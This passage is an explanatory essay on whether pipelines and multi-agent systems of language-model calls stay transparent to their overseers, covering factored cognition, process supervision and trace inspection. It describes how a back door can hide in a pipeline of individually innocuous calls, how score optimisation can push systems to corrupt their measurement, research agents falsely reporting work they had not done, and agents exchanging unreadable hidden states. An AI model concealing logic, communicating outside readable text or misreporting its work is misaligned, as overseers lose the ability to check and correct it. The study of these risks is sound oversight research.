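# Do composed language model pipelines stay transparent or develop opaque collective behavior?

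## What is a composed language model pipeline, and what would make it transparent?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A composed language model pipeline uses such a model many times on a single task and feeds the text from some of these uses into others. Developers build pipelines to extract figures from medical papers, look for security flaws in software and write large programs. Pipelines also appeal to people who worry about the oversight of AI, because anyone can read the text that passes between the parts, whereas nobody can simply read off how a large model reached an answer from the billions of numbers inside it. But the whole system may not be transparent, since readable parts could together produce results in a way that nobody planned or notices.

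A *model call* is one use of a language model, which takes in text and returns text. The *context* of a call is all the text given to the model, such as an instruction, a question and a few paragraphs of a document. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training. A *pipeline* is a set of model calls, often with ordinary code between them, in which the output of some calls is the input of others. The *decomposition* is the way the task is split into subtasks for separate calls, and the *trace* is the stored record of every input, output and action in one run. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools or memory and chooses its own next step. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a short primer from a research lab that did much of the early work in this area, uses the term *factored cognition* for breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent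 tasks".

### A worked example: did the trial use a placebo?

Suppose a researcher is reviewing clinical trials and wants to know, for each one, whether it used a placebo, an imitation of the treatment without the active ingredient. A trial divides its participants into groups, or arms, and each arm gets a different treatment. One natural approach is to find the passages about the arms, list the arms, and then judge whether any of them received a placebo. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a pipeline from Ought that does roughly this. The models they used are long out of date, but the design is easy to follow. They also published a simplified trace of one run, on a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. One branch of that trace looks like this:

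| Step | What the step works from | Output in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passages | Two paragraphs at a time, and the question of which better describes the arms | Paragraph 12 beats paragraph 7, and so on |
| Extract the arms | The top-ranked paragraphs | Azithromycin; placebo |
| Describe each arm | The paragraphs most relevant to that arm | One arm got the antibiotic; the other got the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle |
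| Classify the arms | The names and descriptions of the arms | Yes, one looks like a placebo |
| Check the blinding | A follow-up question: could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Combine (code, no model) | The two answers above | Unclear |

The code in the last row returns "Unclear" whenever participants could tell which arm they were in, because a placebo is meant to prevent that. But the model's answer that they could tell is wrong, or at least contradicts the trial's description. The bottles and labels were identical, and the pipeline had already extracted the detail about the bottles when the model gave that answer.

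Despite this mistake, the pipeline reached the right answer because it had a second branch, in which a separate call judged whether each paragraph of the paper, by itself, indicated a placebo. One paragraph described the placebo outright, so this branch returned "Yes". A final rule kept that "Yes" because "Unclear" did not contradict it.

Reppert and colleagues also tried putting as much of the paper as would fit into one prompt, asking the model to think step by step, and then asking for a verdict. They complained that the answer was hard to check because nobody could tell which part of the paper it rested on. If such a call had returned "Yes" for the azithromycin trial, it might have left no record of which passages mattered or whether the model had identified the arms. The model might also have made the same mistake about the bottles and reached the right answer anyway. Current models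 often write out a good deal of reasoning before they answer, which helps, but the reasoning and the answer come from the same call, so a reviewer has no separate step to correct and run again.

### Inspectable, faithful, comprehensible

"Transparent" can mean different things. The placebo pipeline is *inspectable*, meaning it records its intermediate steps in a form people can read. A reviewer can open the trace, go to the question about blinding and see the mistake.

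The reviewer cannot see why the model made it. A trace is *faithful* if it records what actually produced the result, and this one is only partly faithful. Where code joins the steps, the record is complete, because anyone can apply the rule to the recorded answers and get the recorded output. But it is incomplete inside a call. When classifying the arms, the model writes reasons before its answer, as prompted, but nothing in the trace shows that those reasons led to the answer.

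Reppert and colleagues give a condition under which written reasoning must have contributed to the answer. One call writes the reasoning, and a second call solves the task from that text, without other information that would let it solve the task directly. The call that classifies the arms nearly meets this condition, since it receives the names and descriptions of the arms rather than the paper. An error in the extraction would therefore probably cause an error in the classification. But if a well-known trial was in the model's training data, the model might identify it from the name of the drug and answer from memory, and the trace would look the same.

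A system is *comprehensible* if a person can understand and predict it as a whole with the time and skill available. One run on one paper probably qualifies. But the second branch makes a call for every paragraph, so a review of four hundred papers with sixty paragraphs each produces 24,000 small judgements, not counting the comparisons between passages. Although every entry is in plain English, a person who wanted to know how the pipeline behaves in general, and on which sorts of paper it fails, would need to study the entries much as a researcher would, by sampling, counting and looking for patterns.

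For contrast, Reppert and colleagues wrote a keyword search for words like "open-label" and "placebo". It is transparent in all of these senses, and it did almost as well as the pipeline on the yes-or-no question (94% against 98%), but it was very bad at describing what the placebo was. People use pipelines because such a simple method is rarely adequate for harder questions.

### Members, designers and observers

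Opacity also depends on who is looking. A member of the system, here a single model call, has only its own context. The call that judges one paragraph of the azithromycin paper never receives the other paragraphs, the list of arms or the final verdict. The designer wrote the steps, the prompts and the rules that join them, and so knows what can happen in any run, but not what happened in a particular one. To learn that, someone has to act as an observer, who has the whole trace.

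The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) calls a pipeline's reusable design the *template*. It comprises the steps, the links between them, the settings of each step (such as its prompt and choice of model), the policy for what runs next, and the changes the system may make to the structure. The *realized graph* is the structure that one run actually used. The *execution trace* is a sequence of entries, each with a state, an action, the resulting observation and the cost, and a designer who knows the template perfectly can still predict it wrongly.

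This happened at Ought, where the team added the trial-arms branch because it mirrored how they read papers themselves. When they went through the traces, they found that almost all of the improvement in classification over their earlier system came from the paragraph-by-paragraph branch. Each time the arms branch leaned towards a placebo, its follow-up check on blinding answered that participants could perhaps work out their own group, and the branch ended at "Unclear". The mistake about the identical bottles was part of this pattern, which cancelled out the branch's contribution. The designers had not planned this and discovered it by reading the traces, since accuracy scores for the full pipeline would not have revealed it.

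The fact that no member of a pipeline has the full picture is therefore little evidence that the pipeline is opaque. Members are given narrow contexts deliberately, and researchers of distributed cognition, who study thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records, long ago described human crews with the same gap between what a member and an observer can know. Even the member in charge can lack the full picture. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, describes systems in which a lead agent hands work to subagents. Each subagent has its own context and returns only condensed findings, and critical details are often lost after several handoffs. An observer with the subagents' full records would know things that the lead agent does not. That advantage depends on good records, and according to the guide,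 working out what happened takes careful logging when agents react to one another's messages instead of following a set sequence.

### Fixed pipelines and self-organising systems

How much the designer knows in advance depends on who divides the work. A developer sets the steps of a fixed pipeline in code, while the agents in a self-organising system divide the work among themselves as they go. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly distinguishes "workflows", which follow "predefined code paths", from agents, which direct their own process.

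A fixed pipeline can behave differently from one run to the next. Yue and colleagues count a design as static even if it contains a branch such as "retry once if the search fails", because the author wrote that branch beforehand. They call a design dynamic when the system selects, generates or rewires part of its own structure for a particular run. They judge static designs easier to inspect and constrain, but brittle when inputs or tools change in ways the author did not foresee.

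*EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a current fixed pipeline that closely resembles the placebo example and extracts data from medical studies for systematic reviews. The system proposes a plan that groups the items to extract into stages, and a reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. A fixed compiler then turns the approved plan into code, so no model writes the code that runs. For tables, the pipeline first extracts only the few columns that name each row, such as drug and dose, and then makes one call per row to fill in the rest. It returns every value with a verbatim quotation from the paper, and two reviewers independently check each value. *meta-pipe* (2026) covers an entire systematic review in ten stages, with standard file formats between stages and set points where a person must make a decision.

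The quotations make EviStreams easy to inspect, but they do not prove that the model took a value from the sentence it quoted. A genuine quotation can also concern the wrong study arm. Kosuri and colleagues reviewed 1,003 discrepancies from a sample chosen to be rich in errors. In 160 of them, the model had mixed up arms, time points, patient groups or similar context.

Fixed designs were common in industry in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with systems in real use or in pilots, and 16 of them relied on structured workflows in which developers had laid out the sequence of tasks. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues caution against assuming that these figures will last.

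Splitting up a task is less obviously a way to get better answers than it was in 2023. When Kosuri and colleagues collapsed their pipeline into a single prompt, overall accuracy changed by at most 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found something similar when it compared a single coding agent with one that delegates to subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, although hard tasks gained more. For routine work, then, much of the case for decomposition now rests on control and ease of checking, which makes it more important that the checking works.

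Some systems fall between the two types. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), the company's coding tool, Claude Code, gained a feature called dynamic workflows in late May 2026. Given a task, the model writes a script that coordinates tens to hundreds of other agents in parallel. A person can read the script and run it again. The script is a template in the full sense, but no human wrote it, so users have to read it to learn what a designer would already know.

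A fully self-organising system may have no such script. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, an identical prompt and access to a shared forum. They were asked to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and nobody told them who should look where. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents with assigned places to search. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the self-organised group found 266 flaws and the assigned agents found 21. This gap overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and made roughly half of its finds outside the assigned areas. Inside those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient per flaw found. Only 12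 flaws turned up in both searches.

The designer of the assigned search could have written down the division of labour before it started, but for the group of 45, an observer can only reconstruct it afterwards from forum posts and logs. Giving such a group an organisation chart may not change much. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a fantasy game, and the games were poor whether the prompt told the agents to form teams, specified the teams or made one agent the chief executive.

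The coding company Cursor runs a system of this kind at much greater speed. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes planner agents that split a goal into pieces and worker agents that carry out the pieces. The arrangement has no fixed layout and grows with the task. Two planners that are unaware of each other can implement the same concept in different ways. At its peak, the system makes around 1,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, every second. All of them pass through a version control system that Cursor built for the purpose, so people can inspect them, but a person who spent one minute on each commit would need almost seventeen hours to review one second of output.

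## Why were factored systems expected to stay legible?

Ought built the placebo pipeline partly because it hoped that AI systems made of small, readable steps would stay understandable even on problems too hard for any person to check directly. It made the case for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), where it says that the argument contains almost no new ideas and gives most of the credit for any that are new to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

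### Iterated amplification

Christiano's version of the idea, iterated amplification, is meant for tasks that are too complicated for people to evaluate, where they can't train a model by demonstrating the task or judging the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building up the training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems.

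Ought illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back immediately. This adds 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and a third adds 250,000, which is more than a century of full-time work. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes, so hardly anyone knows the original question. Ought did not claim to know whether a century of work in 15-minute pieces could replace a century of work by one person, and the purpose of the project was to find out.

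In the training method, a model takes the place of the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the notation Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest form of the method, developers train M to imitate Amp(M), and repeat. If M₀ is the first model, M₁ learns to answer as a human with access to M₀ would, M₂ learns to answer as a human with access to M₁ would, and so on:

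Mₖ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₖ)

Each round of iterated amplification trains a new model to give directly the answer that previously took several calls. The new model doesn't have to write out the subquestions. Iterated amplification is therefore mainly a way to supervise training, and the final model could be as opaque as any other. Ought also wanted people to be able to follow the steps in the running system, which is a stronger requirement.

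### Supervising the process

Ought places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together to improve a score on the final results. In a process-based system, people understand how the task breaks into steps, and they train or check each step on how well it does its own job. For example, an outcome-based developer who wanted a system to answer questions from the web might train a single network to turn questions into answers. A process-based developer would train separate models to write search queries, pull out relevant extracts and summarise them, each from human examples. Most systems fall somewhere between, such as one that keeps those separate steps but learns whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers.

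Having separate parts with sensible names does not make a system process-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that evaluates it and suggests moves. Training adjusted all three together to choose winning moves, so the numbers that pass between them, including the second network's predictions, need not correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

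People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they expected it to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules. In another of Ought's examples, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements might define the question, search for studies, check each one's relevance, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and combine the rest. If no study passes, they relax the question and search again. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for the check that went wrong.

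This requires splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. A person can decide within minutes whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and can show a model how to decide, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a thirty-year forecast is correct. If a step didn't make sense on its own, whoever checked it would first have to learn about all the others. The designer can do the splitting, or the system can do it during a run, since splitting a task is itself a task that people can demonstrate and check.

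One of the two benefits Ought claimed was that, in the short term, AI could become useful for work whose results arrive late or never, such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI safety research. Outcome-based training favours tasks with quick feedback, like keeping people watching videos, and Ought worried that AI would get good at those much sooner than at the work needed to manage AI.

The long-term benefit concerns systems capable enough to game their scores. A score is only a proxy for what people want, and if corrupting the measurement raises the score more easily than doing the job, enough optimisation will eventually produce a system that corrupts the measurement. Ought's alternative is a system in which people understand each part's role and choose the part because they have reasons to think it will fill that role well. Nobody optimises such a system against a final score, so there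 is much less pressure on it to game one. Ought called this "safety by construction". It also expected small calls with little hidden memory to leave less room for knowledge that people could not follow.

Ought itself acknowledged that a developer with a working pipeline can nearly always raise its score by tuning all the steps together, after which the steps may no longer do what their labels suggest. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought imagined that an advanced process-based system might prevent this by having one part reject any change that blurred another part's role. A reader replying on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked why the people maintaining the system would install such a rule when they were under strong pressure to improve results. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win out by being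 cheaper, since many products could share the cost of training one general vision component.

### Withholding the larger context

Even without such tuning, a readable step may not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning. In August 2022 the AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, a research direction in which models reason in writing and people check the writing for signs of danger. This depends on the written reasoning being genuine. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a founder of Ought, replied that factored cognition offered a way to enforce that. If the designer withholds the larger context from each step, the written steps must be complete and must cause the conclusion.

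Two calls, arranged much as in the placebo pipeline, show why. The first turns a document D into a text T, and the second gives an answer A from T alone:

D → T → A

Suppose the document reports that 49 of 63 patients completed a treatment, and the second call has to judge whether too many dropped out. If T leaves out the figures, the second call cannot use them. So if the answer does depend on the figures, then T must contain them, or something that conveys them. And because T is the only route from D to A, changing the document can change the answer only by changing T. In information theory, I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X tells about Y, and a chain like this one obeys

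I(D; A) ≤ I(D; T)

If one call reads a document and a second call sees only the text the first one wrote, the second call's answer cannot contain more information about the document than that text does. A single call that reasons and then answers has no such guarantee, because the model still has access to the document when it answers.

The guarantee fails if the model remembers the document from training, as it might with a well-known trial, or if the wording of a subquestion gives away the larger task. For example, a capable model asked to estimate whether a company's largest customer will leave can guess a good deal about why someone is asking.

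T may also contain the conclusion. If the first call writes five lines of reasoning and ends with "so too many dropped out", the second call can copy the last line. T has still caused the answer, but the reasoning may have played no part. A designer who wants the answer to depend on the reasoning has to remove the conclusion from T, or split the task so finely that no single message reveals the answer.

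Similarly, T is complete in that it contains everything the document contributed, but some of this could be carried by the order of the points or the choice of words, where a human reader would not look for it. Restricting the context also does not make the computation inside each call any more transparent. The argument is therefore stronger for smaller calls, provided that they can still do the job.

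### Iterated Decomposition

Ought tried this while developing Elicit, its AI assistant for searching and summarising research papers. Reppert and colleagues called their method iterated decomposition. A developer begins with the simplest pipeline that could do the task, runs it on papers for which people have already written correct answers, and scores the results. The developer then reads the traces of the failures to find the step that went wrong, and might split that step further, give it more context or rewrite its prompt before running the pipeline again.

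To read the traces, the team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). It records the inputs and outputs of functions in a Python program and displays them as a tree that a developer can expand branch by branch. A table lists all the calls to one function, so the developer can sort and filter hundreds of similar judgements. Selecting a call shows its full prompt, with colours marking the parts that code filled in.

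The team worked on three tasks. Besides the placebo question, they had pipelines extract how participants moved through a trial, including adherence (how far people stuck to their treatment), and answer questions about language-processing papers from a dataset called QASPER. These are the accuracies on papers held back for testing:

| Task | Answers scored | First pipeline | Refined pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
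| Placebo: was there one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo: what was it? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Participant flow: name the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Participant flow: name the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Participant flow: describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these samples are small. The improvement in describing placebos, for instance, is a rise from 5 correct answers to 13.

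The adherence task shows how the traces helped. The first pipeline picked the single paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from it. In 51 of its 64 errors, it reported that the paper did not mention adherence when the paper did. The first step was always at fault in these cases, because the paragraph it chose did not contain the answer. The team replaced it with a selector that kept the paragraphs for which the model assigned the lowest probability to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%. With the new selector and worked examples in the second step's prompt, errors of this kind fell from 51 to 18.

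This is decent evidence that a trace lets a developer find a faulty step, but weaker evidence about decomposition. On participant flow and QASPER, the best pipeline had the same two stages as the first one, selecting passages and then answering. The gains came from a better selector and from the worked examples. The new selector is not especially readable, since it gives each paragraph a numerical score without reasons. Reppert and colleagues report that their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of long papers. Their model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so it often could not read a whole paper at once, a limit that newer models have long since overcome.

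The study also suggests that a step can do worse when it lacks context. Some of the selected paragraphs named a trial's arms without the surrounding explanation, and the second step described the arms poorly. The team tried inserting the missing background into each paragraph in square brackets. With the new selector, this raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it on arms from 78% to 75% and on adherence from 61% to 54%. Most of the adherence information was already clear without added background, and the insertions added noise. Withholding context makes it more likely that the answer came from the written steps, but it can also make those steps harder, and restoring the context is not straightforward.

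These figures measure whether answers were right, not whether the traces were legible. Only the pipeline's developers read the traces, and they already had the correct answers, so their task was far easier than that of a user deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar result. Reppert and colleagues assumed that composition keeps the intermediate state of a computation transparent. They did not test this by asking outsiders to look for errors with and without ICE, or by altering the intermediate text to see whether the answers changed. The closest thing to a test in the earlier work they review is a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues on mathematical word problems. Feedback on the steps made the written reasoning more correct and easier to interpret than feedback on answers alone, but it required more human labelling.

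Reppert and colleagues expected machines to eventually do almost all of the decomposing and supervising, but they hoped people could still understand "in principle" how the models were solving their tasks.

### What became of the programme

In September, Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and had sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit kept the goal, and a few weeks later it was still promising systems built from "bounded components" with direct supervision of the steps.

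Reppert and colleagues predicted that outcome-based training would overtake process supervision unless someone built better infrastructure for the latter, and much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Elicit's *Against RL*, from January 2025, argues that this kind of training pushes models away from transparency by default. Its example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that combining many calls is acceptable if the underlying model has mainly learned to imitate human text, because imitation creates little pressure to go beyond human ability. A model that developers have made more capable through open-ended reinforcement learning does not meet this condition, and today's leading models have had a great deal of such training.

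Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who run Elicit, looked back on the programme in a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller thought it was still an open question how much to check the process and how much to check the output. He also described an informal test from that week, in which his team asked a few research agents to analyse about 100 papers and then asked how many they had really analysed. The typical reply was that the agent had not done the work. Someone who read only the finished report would have missed this. This is only one anecdote, but a process-based system ought to prevent this kind of failure.

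Elicit's remedy is to have a model write the plan and ordinary software carry it out. The research agent writes a program in a small language the company designed, with instructions such as screening a set of papers and then extracting data from each. The program runs as written, so the 9,999th document goes through the same process as the fifth. Stuhlmüller saw similar properties in Claude Code's dynamic workflows. Anthropic (2026) also hosted a talk about a research assistant with this structure, whose planning language is deliberately too limited to express every possible program. This design guarantees that the model is called on every paper, but not that it judges each paper sensibly.

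Decomposition plays a smaller part in Elicit's thinking than it did in Ought's. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) describes the aim as turning tasks that are hard to verify into tasks that are easy to verify, and lists decomposition alongside consistency checks, checks on where information came from, and explicit causal models. In the interview, Stuhlmüller doubted that anyone could soon reduce something like company strategy entirely to steps that a machine can verify. Byun said they had learned from ICE that going through a model's steps in order is often a poor way to find a problem and does not scale. Byun preferred checks such as changing an input to see how much the finding changes. Stuhlmüller still saw value in the trace of what a model did. If it shows that an agent never opened the methods section its claim should rest on, a reader knows to distrust the claim.

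Fixed pipelines such as EviStreams and *meta-pipe* follow the original pattern most clearly today. Elicit has moved towards flexible agents, although it says users can still follow its current agent's methods as it works and trace each claim to a source. Restricted context has spread much more widely, but often in a looser form. Elastic describes Deep Agents, a framework from the software company LangChain, as able to start subagents with isolated contexts and to read and write files. If a subagent can open files that other subagents have written, it can recover the larger context, and Stuhlmüller's argument no longer applies to it.

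### The assumptions

The expectation that factored systems stay legible depends on all of the following:

1. People or models can split the task into short steps that make sense alone, and a step can do its job without the rest of the context.
2. A call works only from the text it receives. It does not recover the larger context from memory, from hints in the wording or through its tools.
3. The next call takes from a message what a human reader would take from it, and relies on the stated reasons as well as the stated conclusion.
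4. Developers judge each step by its own job, and do not tune the steps together for a better final score.
5. If every step passes inspection, the conclusion is sound. This was not safe to assume of early models: in a 2022 result that Reppert and colleagues cite, models gave wrong answers to about 40% of the compound questions for which they had answered every subquestion correctly.
6. Nothing important about the system's behaviour exists only as a pattern across many steps, where someone reading them one at a time would miss it.
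7. The trace contains everything that affected the result, including what agents did outside their messages.
8. Somebody has the time and skill to read the parts of the trace that matter, and can find an error without already knowing the right answer.

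## Must a system built from readable parts be readable?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that a system made of readable parts is not automatically readable as a whole. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write a compiler, and how to program and train a neural network from scratch. He understands the pieces at each level and how they connect, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside a trained network.

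The same applies to safety. A logic gate is a tiny circuit that combines a couple of binary signals into one. A person could watch one gate as a program runs and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from being malicious. Wentworth thought the problem grows as the pieces become smaller and more numerous, and cited plans to split problems into tiny, checkable chunks as an example. If each piece does less, more of the system's behaviour depends on how the pieces are arranged. This is in tension with Stuhlmüller's argument for withholding context, which is stronger for smaller calls.

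### A pipeline of logic gates

Model calls can play the part of the gates. Suppose a company uses a pipeline to approve invoices, and every call gets the same prompt. It contains two answers, each "yes" or "no", and tells the model to reply "no" if both are "yes" and to reply "yes" otherwise. Logicians call this operation NAND, and copies of it are enough to build any logical rule. The smallest version of the pipeline has three calls and uses four facts about an invoice:

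- A: the amount is under the limit
- B: a manager has signed
- C and D: two particular binary digits of the account number are both 1 (one fact for each digit)

| Call | Receives | Ordinary invoice | Odd invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | yes, yes → no | no, no → yes |
| 2 | C, D | no, yes → yes | yes, yes → no |
| 3 | Outputs of calls 1 and 2 | no, yes → **yes** | yes, no → **yes** |

A final "yes" means that the company pays. In full, the rule is

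pay = (A and B) or (C and D)

The first half is the company's policy, and the second half is a back door that pays certain accounts even if the amount is over the limit and nobody has signed. All six answers in the table are correct, and no call's context mentions invoices. Calls 1 and 2 have identical prompts, so a reviewer who read them separately could not tell that one applies the policy and the other bypasses it.

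When the pipeline has three calls, anyone who can see the wiring will work this out in a minute. A more careful thief would open the back door for a single eight-digit account number, which means comparing 27 binary digits and takes no more than 80 calls. A reviewer who tested the pipeline on unsigned invoices with a million random account numbers would have about a 1% chance of finding the back door. An observer could still find it by studying the wiring, starting at the last call and working out what would make it return "yes" without a signature, but checking the calls one at a time would never reveal it.

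Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a language model to carry out simple operations. Prompts were stored in an external memory, and a short program repeatedly fetched a prompt, filled in stored values, sent it to the model and saved whatever values the reply specified, including which prompt to fetch next. With Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, this was enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, a very simple machine that can run any computer program if its memory starts with the right contents.

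The machine has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the current symbol is 0, the machine writes 0, moves one place right and goes to state B. Otherwise, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. One state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 distinct cases. Schuurmans ran the model on all of them and printed the results.

A person who has read those 29 results knows everything that any call in the system can do, but can't tell from them which program is running, because that depends on what was in the memory at the start. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can simulate the same machine without external memory, using 2,027 rules.

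### What the argument proves

Wentworth's counterexample is enough to refute the claim that readable parts always make a readable whole. It gives no reason to think that they never do, and it leaves open how often they fail to in practice.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similar limits apply to other questions about what programs eventually do. Since a pipeline with unlimited memory can run any program, no method of inspection can answer these questions for every possible pipeline. But a developer only has to understand one pipeline, and can choose one that is easy to understand.

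Much simpler systems can also become hard to explain when combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on an answer. It counts a type of model as interpretable if a computer can efficiently produce explanations of its outputs. One kind of explanation is a set of input features whose values determine the output, whatever the values of the other features. For a single decision tree, or a single linear model (which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold), a computer can quickly check whether a given set does this. For ensembles of either, no known method is fast in every case, even when each member is limited to a small fixed size.

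An ensemble of two linear models can be hard to analyze even when each model is trivial by itself. Suppose both models compute the same weighted total of the input features. One outputs "yes" when the total is at least T, the other outputs "yes" when it is at most T, and the ensemble needs both. The ensemble then outputs "yes" only when the total is exactly T. With large weights, determining whether any combination of features hits T exactly is a well-known hard problem.

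An ensemble of only a few decision trees, by contrast, stays easy to explain. Bassan and colleagues also found no such gap for neural networks, where a single network is already as hard to explain, in this sense, as an ensemble. These are worst-case results about voting classifiers, so they do not measure how well a person would understand a pipeline of language model calls. But they suggest that we shouldn't rely on smaller parts to make a system readable, and that the kind and number of parts can matter more.

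### Readable wholes by design

Ivan Vendrov replied to Wentworth that no supporter of factored cognition would disagree with the argument. Vendrov said supporters believe only that people can choose to build readable wholes out of readable parts, as they already do with chip factories, which have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov saw this as more a matter of engineering than of research, and thought the real problem was that equally powerful systems nobody can interpret might be much easier to build.

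An experiment on an old computer chip supports both of them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the processor from an early Atari games console. Other people had already mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and every connection. A simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscientists' standard methods for studying brains to see whether they would reveal how the chip works.

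In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors mattered for only one game, even though they do general jobs such as helping to add numbers. Other methods picked up real signals, including the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording concluded that none of the methods came close to explaining how the chip processes information, even with a perfect record of its simple parts.

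Yet engineering students learn how such a chip works. They learn about registers, which hold numbers, an arithmetic unit, which adds them, and how each module's output depends on its input. A small team designed the chip this way over a few years. People can understand the chip despite its many trivial parts because those parts were organised into larger units with recognisable jobs. Recovering those units from a record of activity is very hard without a description of them.

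So Vendrov's examples are good evidence about pipelines whose structure people have designed, such as EviStreams. They are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's group of 45 bug-hunting agents, which worked out its own division of labour. They are also weak evidence about Wentworth's example, a neural network, because training sets its weights and no engineer chooses what each part does.

Another reader doubted that people understand factories, kernels and armies as well as Vendrov implied, and thought many real-world problems arise because they do not. People have good high-level descriptions of these systems, but not good enough for solid guarantees. Neural networks also have a high-level description, namely that they learn, but it is little help in judging whether one is safe. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's code, for example, but a flaw known as Dirty COW, which let ordinary users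 take full control of a machine, went unfixed from 2007 until 2016.

How much this matters depends on why someone needs to understand the system. Kernel developers can trace a known fault to its source and repair it, but they cannot promise that no others remain. Being able to find and fix faults may well be enough for a pipeline that extracts data from medical papers, but it would not be enough for a system whose first failure could do irreversible damage.

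### Language as the boundary between parts

Engineers can understand a chip's arithmetic unit without tracing the rest of the chip because the boundary between them is simple and well defined. In a pipeline, the boundary between parts is usually natural language. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that the real disagreement was about whether language is a good interface. In this reader's view, a large network of parts can be safe if the interfaces are good and odd interactions are rare, and supporters of factored cognition think language is a good interface.

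Wentworth had never considered that anyone might think language wasn't leaky and lossy, because it seemed so obvious. The problem is usually that someone cannot state clearly what they want, as when a client fails to explain it to a seller, and much less often that two people mean different things by "tree". Someone else pointed out that abstractions are lossy too, so losing information does not by itself make an interface bad.

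A lossy message between calls mainly harms performance. The next call and the human reader miss the same information, so the answer may be worse, but the reader has still seen everything that passed between the calls. A leaky message harms legibility, because the next call may pick up something from it that a human reader would not notice, or the message's meaning may depend on details hidden behind the boundary.

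Loss can still harm legibility indirectly, by giving developers a reason to stop using language. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a "language bottleneck" in which the sending model turns its internal state into tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and the receiving model has to turn them back into an internal state of its own. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents Interlat, a system that removes this step by having agents send each other their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it works.

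Passing hidden states between models is attractive because each one could carry thousands of times more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, though much of this may be redundant. Interlat also trains a process that generates compact messages without putting them into words. The trace of such a system would record every message, but a person could not read any of them without further tools.

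### Yudkowsky's challenge to Christiano

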